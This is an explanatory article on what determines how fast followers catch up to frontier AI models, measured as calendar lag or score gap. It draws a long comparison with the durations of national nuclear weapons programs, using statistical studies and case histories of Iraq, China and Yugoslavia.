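# What determines how long rivals take to catch up to frontier AI capabilities

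## What it means to catch up, and how the delay is measured

When a country or company reaches a new level of technological capability, its rivals usually reach it some time later. Historians and political scientists have long studied this delay in nuclear weapons and missiles, where it determined how long a state had a weapon its opponents lacked. Researchers now also measure it in artificial intelligence (AI). The delays vary widely, and scholars disagree about how much of the variation comes from money and equipment, borrowed or stolen knowledge, skilled people and good management, or the nature of the task.

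The Soviet Union exploded its first nuclear device on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test, according to *International Day against Nuclear Tests*, a page from the CTBTO, which promotes the treaty banning such tests. In a recent AI case, the Chinese company Moonshot released the language model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the two models scored level.

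Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the numbers set during training) and run it on their own machines. Claude is a closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service. The difference matters for security because a developer that has published a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model or watch for misuse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), therefore describes the months before open models catch up as preparation time for people who defend computer networks. The delay also matters for arms control. A government considering a pause in its companies' AI development will want to know how long the pause could last before a rival caught up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Gan, sets out to model this.

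### Months behind and points behind

There are two common ways to state how far behind a follower is. The calendar lag is the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. The capability gap is the difference in score between leader and follower on the same date. Both are measured from a leader, which in AI is usually the frontier, the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date. Sources without inside information can count only publicly known models, and Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

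Raschka measures the lag by comparing the day an open model's weights became public with the first day on which any publicly available closed model had scored as high or higher. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the same rule as a formula, D − T, where D is the follower's release date and T is the earliest date on which a closed model reached that score. yaroslavvb calls the result a "gap", as many people do, although it is a length of time. By this formula, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, which scored 51, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4 in June 2026. The best closed model then scored 60 on the same scale, so the capability gap was 9 points.

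A follower's lag grows by one day every day until it releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed. By then Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points to Kimi's 337. The gap in points stays the same between releases and jumps when the leader releases a stronger model. Comparing two published lags therefore requires checking whether each was measured at the release date or at the date of writing.

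The two measures can also move in opposite directions over longer periods, because the relationship between them depends on how fast the leader improves. Suppose a leader gains 1 point a month in the first year and 2 points a month in the second.

| | Leader's score | Follower's score | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 112 | 106 | 6 points | 6 months |
| End of year 2 | 136 | 128 | 8 points | 4 months |

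At the end of the first year, the follower scores 106, a score the leader passed six months earlier. A year later, the follower scores 128, which is where the leader was four months earlier. The delay has shrunk by two months even though the gap in points has grown, so the follower could accurately be described as either catching up or falling behind.

The research institute Epoch AI rates models on a single scale built from many benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without that technique have gained 6 points a year. A gap of 7 points is half a year of progress at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one.

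Another drawback of points is that 31 on Raschka's index can't be compared with 9 on yaroslavvb's, and neither has an equivalent in nuclear weapons. A delay in months can be compared across fields, though it also depends on what the test covers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model released six months earlier, but similar in cyber skills to one released four months earlier.

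A third measure, the duration of a program, is common in studies of weapons and easy to confuse with the lag, but the two are equal only if the follower starts when the leader succeeds. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Inaugural Soviet Nuclear Test* dates the start of the Soviet nuclear program to a scientific commission of 1940, and the laboratory that coordinated the research to 1943. The project took nine years counted from the commission, or six from the laboratory. The lag behind the United States was four years either way, shorter than the program because Soviet work began before the Americans had finished theirs.

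### Fixed thresholds and moving frontiers

A first nuclear test is a fixed threshold. A state that gets a little closer every year will eventually reach it, even if its rivals have built many better bombs in the meantime. The AI frontier is a moving frontier, which keeps advancing while the follower works.

How long a follower needs to catch up depends on whether the leader keeps improving. A follower that is 8 points behind and gains 2 points a month draws level in four months if the leader stops. If the leader instead gains 1.5 points a month, the gap closes by only half a point a month, and catching up takes sixteen months. If the leader also gains 2 points a month, the follower never catches up. In general, the time needed is the gap divided by the difference between the two speeds, and the follower catches up only if it is faster.

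Even in that last case, the follower reaches every level the leader once held, four months late. This matters if the worry is that criminals will get a model able to break into a company's network unaided, because that takes a fixed level of skill, which steady work will reach whether or not the leader has moved on. If the worry is which country has the best model, only the moving frontier counts. Some disputes over whether followers are "catching up" arise because one writer means reaching a fixed level and another means closing the gap with the leader.

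The follower's speed may also depend on the leader. In Gan's model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly through ideas that reach it from the frontier, and the second source disappears as the gap closes. Gan therefore distinguishes the lag from catch-up time, which is the number of months a leader could halt and still remain ahead. In the paper's illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. In the model, a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research stays ahead, so a follower can match the leader's pace for years with the help of ideas from the frontier and still be too slow to overtake it.

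### What a nuclear program has to do

*Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, divides the work of acquiring a nuclear weapon into three stages. The first and hardest is obtaining fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, so one route is to separate out that isotope in complex and expensive plants. The other is to irradiate uranium in a reactor, which turns part of it into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium chemically. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, counts 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity. The second stage is making the weapon itself, which needs explosives or propellant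 to drive the material together, a layer that reflects neutrons back into it, a source of neutrons to start the reaction at the right moment, and electronics to trigger the weapon. The third is fitting the weapon to an aircraft, missile or other vehicle and preparing to use it.

A state's first nuclear test may come well after it could have made a bomb, and a state can have a bomb without any test, although historians like to use the first test because it has a definite date. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a competent designer can have high confidence in a relatively simple fission bomb without ever setting one off, though an implosion design, which squeezes the material with explosives, needs tests of the explosives alone. A full nuclear test matters much more to a state that wants a very light warhead or a thermonuclear one.

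### What an AI developer has to do

An AI developer's scarcest physical input is compute, the computing power it uses to train, test and run its models. It also needs data and people who know which methods work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the usual order of work. Developers first collect text, images and other material and clean it, removing duplicates and harmful content. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples so that it learns general patterns, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training they refine the model, for instance by rewarding it when it solves a mathematical problem correctly, and alternate this with tests until it performs as they want. Finally, they build software around the model and release it. Throughout this process, companies try ideas in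 small experiments to catch failures before their largest training runs, and these experiments use the same chips as everything else.

Unlike bomb-builders, a follower in AI can take a shortcut called distillation, training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation spreads capabilities faster but cannot by itself advance the frontier, since it requires a stronger model to learn from. Published weights can also be copied easily to any number of computers, whereas every bomb needs its own fissile material.

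AI work has no obvious start date, because a company trains one model, learns from it and goes on to the next, using many of the same people, data and chips. Researchers may disagree about whether a nuclear weapons project began in 1940 or 1943, but they can point to some founding decision. For AI, the lag behind the leader is nearly always the only measure available, so it shouldn't be treated as equivalent to the duration of a nuclear project.

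### The evidence, and who is missing from it

For weapons, the evidence is mostly historical. Statistical studies of nuclear programs can show which traits of a state go with fast or slow progress, although the number of programs is small. Case histories can show how a particular decision or shortage delayed the work, and archives can show what spies and foreign suppliers delivered, and when. Comparing nuclear programs with missile programs provides a check on whether a pattern comes only from the difficulty of making fissile material.

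Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers give to many AI models, can show how large a lag is on a given date but reveal little about its cause. Cases in which a second group reproduced a known result can show how long the work takes once everyone knows it is possible. Spending data can show what leader and follower each paid. Formal models like Gan's can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but checking whether the assumptions hold takes other evidence. Outsiders have plenty of scores and dates for AI models but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, limited knowledge of how companies build their most advanced ones. The old weapons programs offer few cases, though some are known in great detail.

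All of this evidence shares a weakness, which is that researchers can time only the rivals that tried. Suppose ten states could start a bomb project, but only the three with the strongest industries do, and they finish in five, six and seven years. Their average of six years would be a poor forecast for the other seven, which might need fifteen years or never finish. This selection problem is hard to remove because the same factors affect both the choice to try and the result. The Office of Technology Assessment held that non-technical factors, such as a government's ability to manage long and complex projects, may dominate both whether a country decides to seek nuclear weapons and how likely it is to succeed. The bias does not always make catching up look faster than it would be for most rivals, since a weak state that feels threatened may try anyway and raise the average.

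The mix of states trying to build nuclear weapons can also change over the decades. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, found that early projects succeeded quickly, while later ones took longer and failed more often, even though one would expect latecomers to a fixed threshold to arrive sooner when the basic principles of bomb design have long been public. The difference may be partly due to how states ran their projects and partly to which states were still trying by then, and a list of dates cannot separate these two explanations.

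Most published comparisons choose the best open model as the follower after the scores are in, so they measure the lag of the fastest of many followers. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model and then two days old, was 177 days behind. Developers that ran out of money or never released a model have no measured lag.

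## Quantitative studies of how long nuclear programs took

Studies of how long it takes to build a nuclear weapon usually start from the list of seventeen national projects in Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*. Hymans measures each project from the leaders' decision to pursue the bomb until the first successful explosion, the deployment of working weapons if that came before any test, or the leaders' decision to give up. Most of the dates come from Singh and Way (2004), who recorded in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* whether states had explored the idea of nuclear weapons, actively pursued them or acquired them. Hymans's list leaves out states that only explored. The table's last column gives the year each government decided to start according to Koch (2014), who re-examined the history of every program in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*.

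| State | Start (Hymans) | Outcome | Years | Start (Koch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | Bomb, 1945 | 3 | 1942 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | Bomb, 1949 | 4 | 1943 |
| United Kingdom | 1946 | Bomb, 1952 | 6 | 1941 |
| France | 1954 | Bomb, 1960 | 6 | 1954 |
| China | 1955 | Bomb, 1964 | 9 | 1955 |
| Israel | 1958 | Bomb, 1973 | 15 | 1956 |
| India | 1964 | Bomb, 1974 | 10 | 1964 |
| Libya | 1970 | Gave up, 2003 | 33 | 1969 |
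| South Korea | 1970 | Gave up, 1978 | 8 | 1971 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Bomb, 1990 | 18 | 1972 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Bomb, 1979 | 5 | 1974 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Gave up, 1987 | 13 | 1947 |
| Brazil | 1978 | Gave up, 1990 | 12 | 1979 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Bomb, 2009 | 29 | 1968 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Gave up, 1991 | 9 | 1971 |
| Iran | 1985 | No bomb by 2011 | 26 | 1974 |
| Syria | 2001 | Gave up, 2007 | 6 | 1979 |

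All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, only three succeeded, taking about seventeen years on average. Six others ended without a bomb, and the tenth, Iran's, had been running for a quarter of a century when Hymans wrote.

Some specialists expected nuclear weapons to be easy or quick to build. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little difficulty producing bombs. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, who had worked in the American nuclear program, wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialized society with enough determination could build one in less than three years.

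Hymans blames the slowdown on leaders who interfered with their scientists' work, an argument that rests mainly on case histories. He rejects two technical explanations. The first is that later starters knew less about nuclear technology. But most of them had run a research reactor for years before they decided to build a bomb, whereas the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began when the whole field was new. The second is that later starters chose a harder route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. But most states tried both, and the United States finished both at almost the same time.

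### How the choice of dates changes the record

How long a nuclear program took depends on which decision counts as its start. Britain's took six years if counted from 1946, but eleven if counted from October 1941, when Britain launched its secret Tube Alloys project. Jo and Gartzke (2006) use the 1941 date in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*. Koch also uses 1941, but notes that the government formally decided to build a bomb only in January 1947, less than six years before the first British test. British scientists worked on the American project for part of the time between 1941 and 1947.

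The end date can be just as uncertain. Israel has never announced a test, and Hymans's figure of fifteen years implies that it succeeded in 1973. Jo and Gartzke date the start of the program to 1955 and treat Israel as a nuclear state from 1966, eleven years later, when it had the components ready to assemble.

The length of India's program is even harder to measure. Prime Minister Shastri authorized work on an underground explosion in 1964, Indira Gandhi revoked the project in 1966 and then authorized another in 1972, and India exploded a device in 1974. According to Jo and Gartzke, it did not have weapons components ready for quick assembly until 1988. Depending on which start and end dates are used, India took 2, 10, 16 or 24 years. The two-year figure is misleading because a group of scientists continued the work without official approval between 1967 and 1971.

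North Korea matters most for the slowdown. Hymans dates its project from 1980, and Jo and Gartzke from 1982, when South Korean intelligence first reported construction at the Yongbyon nuclear site. Koch chooses 1968 as a cautious estimate, partly because a South Korean source reported that the North had asked China for weapons technology after China's 1964 test. A 1968 start moves the slowest successful project into the earlier group. With Koch's start dates and Hymans's end dates, the eight successful projects begun before 1970 took almost thirteen years on average. The two begun later, in Pakistan and South Africa, averaged eleven and a half, so the slowdown among successful projects disappears. Even with Hymans's start dates, leaving out North Korea cuts the later average from seventeen years to eleven and a half.

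The size of the drop in the success rate also depends on which programs are counted. Koch identifies 24, including early ones in Germany, Japan, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden and Taiwan that never produced a bomb. On that list, eight of the sixteen programs that began before 1970 succeeded, against two of the eight that began later, so the rate falls from 50 to 25 percent instead of from 100 to 30 percent.

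Neither list is clearly right. Defeat in war ended the German and Japanese projects, and Hymans would call some of the others explorations. Argentina appears on Koch's list and on Jo and Gartzke's, but Hymans leaves it out because his research convinced him that it never had a weapons project. Hymans warns that every such list is unreliable, but says that other lists of dedicated projects show the same trends as his. Koch's broader list gives much weaker support to the claim that later projects did worse.

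### What a hazard model measures

The seventeen-year average covers only successful projects, so it leaves out Libya's 33 fruitless years and Iran's 26, although they are strong evidence of slow progress. Hazard models, also called survival or event-history models, include this evidence. They estimate the hazard, which is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. A project that is still running contributes data for every year in which it could have finished but did not.

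Hymans's table is enough for a simple estimate of the hazard, or the chance of success in any one year of work. The seven early projects ran for a total of 53 years and produced seven bombs, so their hazard was about 13 percent. The ten later projects ran for a total of 159 years and produced three bombs, so theirs was about 2 percent. The hazard was therefore roughly seven times higher in the early group, although the average time to success was only a little more than twice as long in the later one. The two comparisons differ because the hazard includes the years spent on unsuccessful projects, while the average time to success leaves them out.

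This calculation assumes that a stopped project would have kept the same 2 percent chance had it continued. The true chance was lower if leaders tend to cancel projects that are going badly, and may have been higher if they cancel for diplomatic reasons. The calculation also assumes the same chance in the first year as in the tenth, which cannot be right, since nobody finishes a bomb in the first year.

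More elaborate models let the hazard change over time and estimate how much each trait of a state multiplies it. A hazard ratio of 2 means that the trait doubles the yearly chance. The Cox model, which Koch uses, estimates these ratios without assuming that the underlying hazard rises or falls over time. Like most hazard models, it assumes that the event will eventually happen to every state, which is a poor fit because most states will never want a bomb. Koch acknowledges the problem and proposes a model that would treat the states that will never start as a separate population.

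### Which factors predict starting, and which predict finishing

Much of the research on nuclear proliferation is about why states want the bomb. Narang (2017) observes in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* that far less of it covers how they try to get one, even though the method affects the chance of success. The main statistical studies therefore provide more evidence about which states start programs or end up with weapons than about how long the programs take.

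Jo and Gartzke study starting a nuclear weapons program separately from possessing weapons. For each country and year up to 2002, they score latent ability to make a bomb from 0 to 7, with one point each for uranium deposits, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear engineers, specialists in electronics and explosives, production of nitric acid, and electricity. They first analyze which states had an active weapons program in a given year, and then which of the states that already had a program possessed weapons.

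*Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity* (Coles, Dalton and colleagues, 2011), a study for the US Department of Energy, summarizes the results. Security threats and technical capability helped to explain which states had nuclear programs, while security threats, economic capacity and domestic politics helped to explain which had weapons. Technical capability therefore seems to matter more for starting a program, and economic capacity more for finishing one. But possession is a poor measure of speed. A state that built its bomb in 1949 counts as a possessor in every later year, so states that got the bomb early count for more than those that got it late. A state that took eighteen years also looks the same as one that took five once both have finished.

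Singh and Way used a hazard model to estimate a state's yearly chance of acquiring nuclear weapons. According to Coles and colleagues' summary of the results, the strongest predictor by far was industrial capacity, an index that reflects energy use, electricity and steel. It raised the chance about 24-fold. A long-running rivalry with another state raised it about eightfold, though the statistical evidence for that was weaker. Income per head had no clear effect. An alliance with a great power appeared to cut the chance by 64 percent, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

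The size of the industrial effect is hard to interpret because the figure mixes the ability to build weapons with the desire for them. A state with no steel industry and no wish for a bomb counts as evidence that industry matters. In a second type of analysis, a logistic regression, industrial capacity had a coefficient of 22.59, which would multiply the odds by several billion. Coefficients that large usually appear when every state that succeeded had the trait in question. Such data can suggest that some industry is necessary, but they cannot show how much time a state saves by having more of it.

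Koch studied what leads states to start a nuclear program, using data on every country from 1939 onwards (3,258 country-years). States were more likely to start one if they had operated a nuclear reactor for more than three years, and also if they had a rival that had nuclear weapons or was seeking them. Koch estimated that such a rival made starting about ten times as likely, or five times when the model also controlled for rivalries in general. Koch found no detectable effect from income per head, civil nuclear agreements, defense pacts or ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

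Some of these results are fragile. The strength of a rival's conventional forces had a modest effect, which was no longer statistically significant when Koch removed either Israel or Pakistan from the data. The effect of having a nuclear rival just missed the usual threshold for significance when Koch used Jo and Gartzke's start dates instead.

*Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012) notes that studies comparing democracies with dictatorships repeatedly found that regime type had little or no effect on the decision to pursue the bomb. The paper looks instead at personalist dictatorships, in which one leader rules with few institutional checks, and finds that they were more likely than other governments to seek nuclear weapons. If such leaders also interfere most with their scientists, as Hymans's argument suggests, some of the states most likely to seek the bomb would also take the longest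 to build it.

Mattiacci and Jones use a multistate model in which a state can move into pursuit of nuclear weapons, on to acquisition, or back out again, and they estimate the chance of each move separately. Latent nuclear capability made pursuit, acquisition and reversal all more likely. They argue that a capable state is more willing to stop because it could restart easily. International non-proliferation rules discouraged states without a program from seeking weapons, but made states that already had programs less likely to give them up. A simple comparison of treaty members with non-members could therefore miss both effects, which may be one reason Koch found none.

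A state that stops its nuclear program after eight years may have run into problems it could not solve or decided that it was close enough to a weapon. The length of the program means something different in each case, and studies that treat every abandoned project as a technical failure miss this distinction.

Koch's second analysis, which bears more directly on pace, covers 370 program-years and examines when leaders chose to accelerate a program, for example by ordering a crash effort or a new production plant. The clearest predictor was the independence of the nuclear agency. Koch scored this by whom the agency reported to, how far the executive controlled it and who oversaw it, and each step up the scale doubled the chance of an acceleration. The yearly chance reached 25 percent for the most independent agencies and stayed below 3 percent for the least. Governments with firm civilian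 control over the military were also more likely to accelerate, at up to about 15 percent a year against 3 percent or less where control was weak, though the statistical evidence for this was less strong. Foreign threats, a major factor in why states started programs, had no clear effect on whether they accelerated them, and neither did the number of civil nuclear agreements.

Deciding to speed up a nuclear program does not guarantee progress. Koch records accelerations in Iraq in 1973, 1981 and 1990, but Iraq never built a bomb, while Israel built one with no acceleration on record before the 1970s. Slow progress can itself cause an acceleration. This seems to have happened in Iran in 1997, when the Supreme Leader, apparently tired of waiting, told the new president to speed up the program. Because leaders make these decisions in secret, Koch may have missed some, and decisions to slow down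 were too few for reliable statistics.

The table shows what these studies imply for each factor. The last column has the least evidence behind it because none of the studies directly measures how each factor shortens the time between deciding to build a bomb and having one.

| Factor | Starting a program | Acquiring weapons | Finishing quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and technical capacity | Yes | Yes, the strongest predictor | Unclear: later projects had more reactor experience and took longer |
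| Wealth | No clear effect | Studies disagree | No sign of it |
| Outside threat | Yes, especially a nuclear rival | Yes, on weaker evidence | No clear effect on decisions to accelerate |
| Non-proliferation rules | Studies disagree | Discourage states without a program | Unlikely to explain the slowdown |
| Foreign help | No clear effect from civil agreements | Not tested in these studies | No clear effect from civil agreements on decisions to accelerate |

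The last column's entries on wealth and treaties are based on *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*. States whose projects failed had a higher average income per head when they started than states that succeeded, and Iraq spent about a billion dollars without getting a bomb. The treaty's inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, but projects were already slowing down in the 1970s and 1980s. The figures on foreign help cover only ordinary civil cooperation, such as agreements to supply reactors. Other researchers have separately tested the effect of help with weapons designs or fissile material.

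### The shortest schedule and the fissile-material bottleneck

Another way to estimate how long a bomb takes is to list the tasks and work out how fast they could follow one another. The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, sets the shortest possible length of the project. Suppose a state needs two years to get a pilot enrichment plant working, three to build a full-sized one and one to produce enough uranium for a bomb. Meanwhile, another team designs the weapon in three years. Final assembly takes six months, so the project lasts six and a half years. Finishing the design in half the time would not shorten the project, because assembly would still have to wait for the uranium. Building the full-sized plant twice as fast would shorten it by a year and a half.

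Fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, and getting it usually lies on a nuclear project's critical path, as it did in Koch's chronology of Pakistan. Pakistan decided to build a bomb in 1972 and first produced low-enriched uranium in 1978, but it did not produce highly enriched uranium until 1983. That year it also carried out a cold test, which detonates a device without weapons-grade material in its core. By 1986 its aircraft could deliver a bomb. Getting the material took eleven of the fourteen years from the decision to a deliverable bomb. India was the only state on Hymans's list that had ready access to separated fissile material when it began, and it exploded a device two years after Indira Gandhi's go-ahead, helped by the unofficial work described above.

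Designing and assembling a weapon can become the bottleneck when a state already has the material and can skip enrichment. After it invaded Kuwait in 1990, Iraq started a crash program to make a single bomb from highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied years earlier. The government wanted the bomb within six months, but according to *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, the work ran into technical problems and made almost no progress.

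Planned and actual dates can be compared in a few other cases. Koch reports that South Africa's government urged its scientists in 1975 to be ready for a first test by the end of that year, and Jo and Gartzke date the country's first weapon to 1979. China exploded its first device three years before its original target date. These cases are too few to establish a typical overrun, and a target set to pressure scientists may not have been a serious forecast.

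Schedules built from average task times also tend to be too short when several tasks must finish before the next can start. Suppose two teams must both finish before assembly can begin, and each is equally likely to need four years or six. Each team takes five years on average, but the average wait for assembly is five and a half, because both teams finish in four years only a quarter of the time. With five such teams, the average wait is more than 5.9 years, because at least one team will almost certainly need six. Simulations that draw the length of each task at random capture this effect.

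Reed and Stillman's forecast of less than three years looks like an estimate of the shortest possible schedule. On Hymans's dates, none of the ten successful states met it, and only the United States came close, at three years. Britain and France, both well-industrialized, took six years, and half of the ten took nine or more. Some of the extra time comes from choice rather than difficulty. Narang distinguishes states that sprint openly for a bomb from those that hedge, developing the ability without committing to build one, and those that hide their work. A hedger has no reason to follow the shortest schedule, and a state that hides its plants may have to build them more slowly to avoid detection.

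### How much ten successes can support

Statisticians often use a rule of thumb that a model of this kind needs about ten events for each factor it tests, so ten successful bomb projects would support one factor. Singh and Way's hazard model, as Coles and colleagues present it, has eleven factors. Koch's model of accelerations has more events, because a single program can accelerate several times, but repeated decisions by the same government are not independent evidence. With so few cases, a factor that is not statistically significant may still matter, and one that is significant may depend on a single country, as conventional threat did in Koch's data.

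On Hymans's list of seventeen projects, the fall in the success rate is hard to attribute to chance, but the slowdown among successful projects might be due to chance. If the ten successes were scattered at random over the seventeen projects, all seven early projects would be among them only about once in 160 tries. If the durations of the ten successful projects were shuffled at random, the three later ones would have a total at least as long as the real one about once in fifteen tries. Neither calculation allows for mistakes in the dates or disagreement about which projects belong on the list, and those affect the result at least as much as chance does.

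The early and late groups differ in many ways that could account for the later group's longer projects and more frequent failures. The later starters were mostly developing countries, they began after the NPT opened for signature in 1968, and many had weaker state institutions. South Africa is the only later starter that finished in less than ten years, and one exception is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

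## Case studies of how states managed their nuclear projects

Hymans attributes the difference between the quick early projects and the slow later ones to how governments treated their scientists. Hymans argues that the speed at which a state can build a bomb depends on politics as well as technology, though intelligence agencies usually treat it as a technical question. The work needs many people to tackle difficult problems with enthusiasm and care for years, and leaders can unintentionally ruin the conditions that make this possible. The evidence comes mainly from the histories of Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina.

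### How weak institutions waste time

Hymans's theory begins with the type of state. In a Weberian legal-rational state (after the sociologist Max Weber), officials follow general rules, are appointed for their qualifications and have some protection if they tell a minister that a plan won't work. A neo-patrimonial state may have the same ministries on paper, but the ruler treats them as personal property, and officials keep their jobs by pleasing the ruler. Hymans treats these as two ends of a scale, and a state can move along it over time.

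The strength of a state's institutions affects how far its leader can interfere in a nuclear project. Any leader who wants a bomb is tempted to hurry the people building it. Strong institutions allow the leader to provide money and encouragement but make it hard to take over the laboratory. If institutions are weak, the leader can set the timetable, choose the technical method and jail anyone who objects. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, illustrates the attitude behind such interference with Iran, where two management researchers found that the government preferred loyal staff to qualified ones, on the grounds that a loyal person can learn new skills.

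Interference destroys professional autonomy, the freedom of scientists and engineers to run technical work without political direction. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) collects three reviews of Hymans's book and a reply by Hymans. In the reply, Hymans writes that respecting this autonomy requires leaders to give scientists ample resources, let them control their own working methods and win their emotional commitment, most often by appealing to national pride.

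Projects take longer and cost more when scientists lose autonomy, because frightened people work badly. Scientists who could go to prison for a failed test have good reason to hide poor results, avoid decisions and blame other teams. Gaurav Kampani, one of the reviewers, points out that this reverses the usual economic theory of organizations, in which managers control their staff through rewards and threats.

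Unlike explanations based on money or willpower, the theory implies that a leader who pushes harder should get the bomb later if the state's institutions are weak. A state with strong institutions may get it quickly even under a lukewarm government. Hymans cites France, which tested a bomb within six years although several prime ministers had tried to bury the decision to build one.

### Iraq: money and equipment without a bomb

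Iraq's nuclear project had money, imported equipment and a ruler who wanted the bomb, but these were not enough for it to succeed. If Hymans is right, the project should have advanced while Saddam Hussein left the scientists alone and stalled once his circle took control.

Before 1981, Saddam repeatedly dismissed and jailed nuclear officials and scientists. Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear scientist, was put under house arrest after he objected to the jailing of a colleague. After Israel bombed the unfinished Osiraq reactor in June 1981, Saddam released Jafar and put him in charge of a dedicated weapons project. The attack had stirred the scientists' national pride, and by Hymans's account the work went well for a while.

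Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel then took over the project, in May 1987 according to *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs 2013), a review of Hymans's book. Kamel abruptly dropped electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to sort uranium isotopes, in favor of gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed. Much of the earlier work lost its value. He also made scientists compete against each other, which led them to repeat work others had already finished, and he bought equipment on the black market so openly that foreign governments began to notice.

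Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long it would take to get the first machine running. Obeidi thought two years but, afraid of displeasing Kamel, said one. Kamel gave him 45 days, about a sixteenth of Obeidi's real estimate. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run.

By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's nuclear program had run for ten years without producing any weapons-grade uranium. Robert Kelley, a former international inspector, called it a "spectacular failure". Inspectors who arrived after the war found many large, well-equipped secret plants. Hymans believes that a motivated, professional team could probably have used them to build a bomb within a couple of years, though nobody can test that.

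### China: a test under Mao

China's first nuclear test is harder for the theory to explain. Hymans classes Mao Zedong's China as broadly neo-patrimonial, which by his theory should have meant a slow or failed project. But *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reports that China exploded a 22-kiloton device on 16 October 1964. That was nine years after the start date Hymans uses, and only six years after May 1958, when Chinese leaders decided to pursue nuclear weapons, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Chinese Nuclear Strategic Policies, 1958-1972* (2012).

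Hymans attributes the program's record to divisions within the Chinese state. Mao led a faction that wanted personal rule, while President Liu Shaoqi led another that wanted a rule-bound bureaucracy on the Soviet model. The nuclear program did exceptionally well when Liu's side was stronger and ran into trouble when Mao's was. General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the program, also found ways to shield its scientists from the political interference common elsewhere in the country.

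By 1960 the Chinese had grown frustrated with the Soviet Union's "stranglehold" on key technical data, as Nie (1960) told Mao in *Report by Nie Rongzhen to Mao Zedong Regarding Science and Technology*. The bomb's designers began as a group of recent graduates with an average age of 23, led by a physicist named Deng. They still had a design by September 1963, according to the South China Morning Post's *How China’s ‘father of 2 bombs’ only emerged from the shadows*. The historian Zuoyue Wang found that nationalism helped carry Chinese physicists through harsh political purges and into the weapons program. Hymans thinks a project needs this kind of commitment.

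The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against his rivals and the bureaucracy, allows a comparison of China's nuclear program before and after it began. In an interview with The Diplomat (*Jacques E. C. Hymans*, 2012), Hymans said that the program deteriorated quickly once Mao launched the campaign, and did not make significant technical progress again until about a decade after Mao's death. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with Iraq because the ruler and many of the scientists stayed the same.

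But the decline was not immediate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* recounts that in October 1966, during the first year of the campaign, China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead in a test that Nie supervised. Kampani also points out that although the Cultural Revolution badly disrupted China's program for submarine-launched missiles, the program took nearly two more decades after Mao, when institutions were stronger and foreign technology was easier to get. Something besides political interference must have slowed it.

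Nie's role also poses a problem for the theory. Hibbs concludes from the Chinese case that a project does best with high priority, a gifted manager and no interference from politicians. If success depended on one exceptional general, China's institutions explain less of it. Hymans partly agrees, writing that institutions create strong tendencies but exceptional people can overcome them. This makes the theory more realistic but also harder to disprove, because any success in a badly governed state can be attributed to a gifted manager.

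### Yugoslavia and Argentina: losing good scientists and trusting a bad one

Hymans uses Yugoslavia to test the claim that a badly run project may gain little from foreign help and can even suffer from it, because foreign contacts give its best people a chance to leave. Yugoslavia's project seemed likely to succeed. The United States and the Soviet Union both gave it reactors, and Norway trained its staff to extract plutonium. The head of Norway's nuclear program visited in 1952 and thought Yugoslavia needed only money to reach Norway's technical level. The project's budget then rose every year until 1961.

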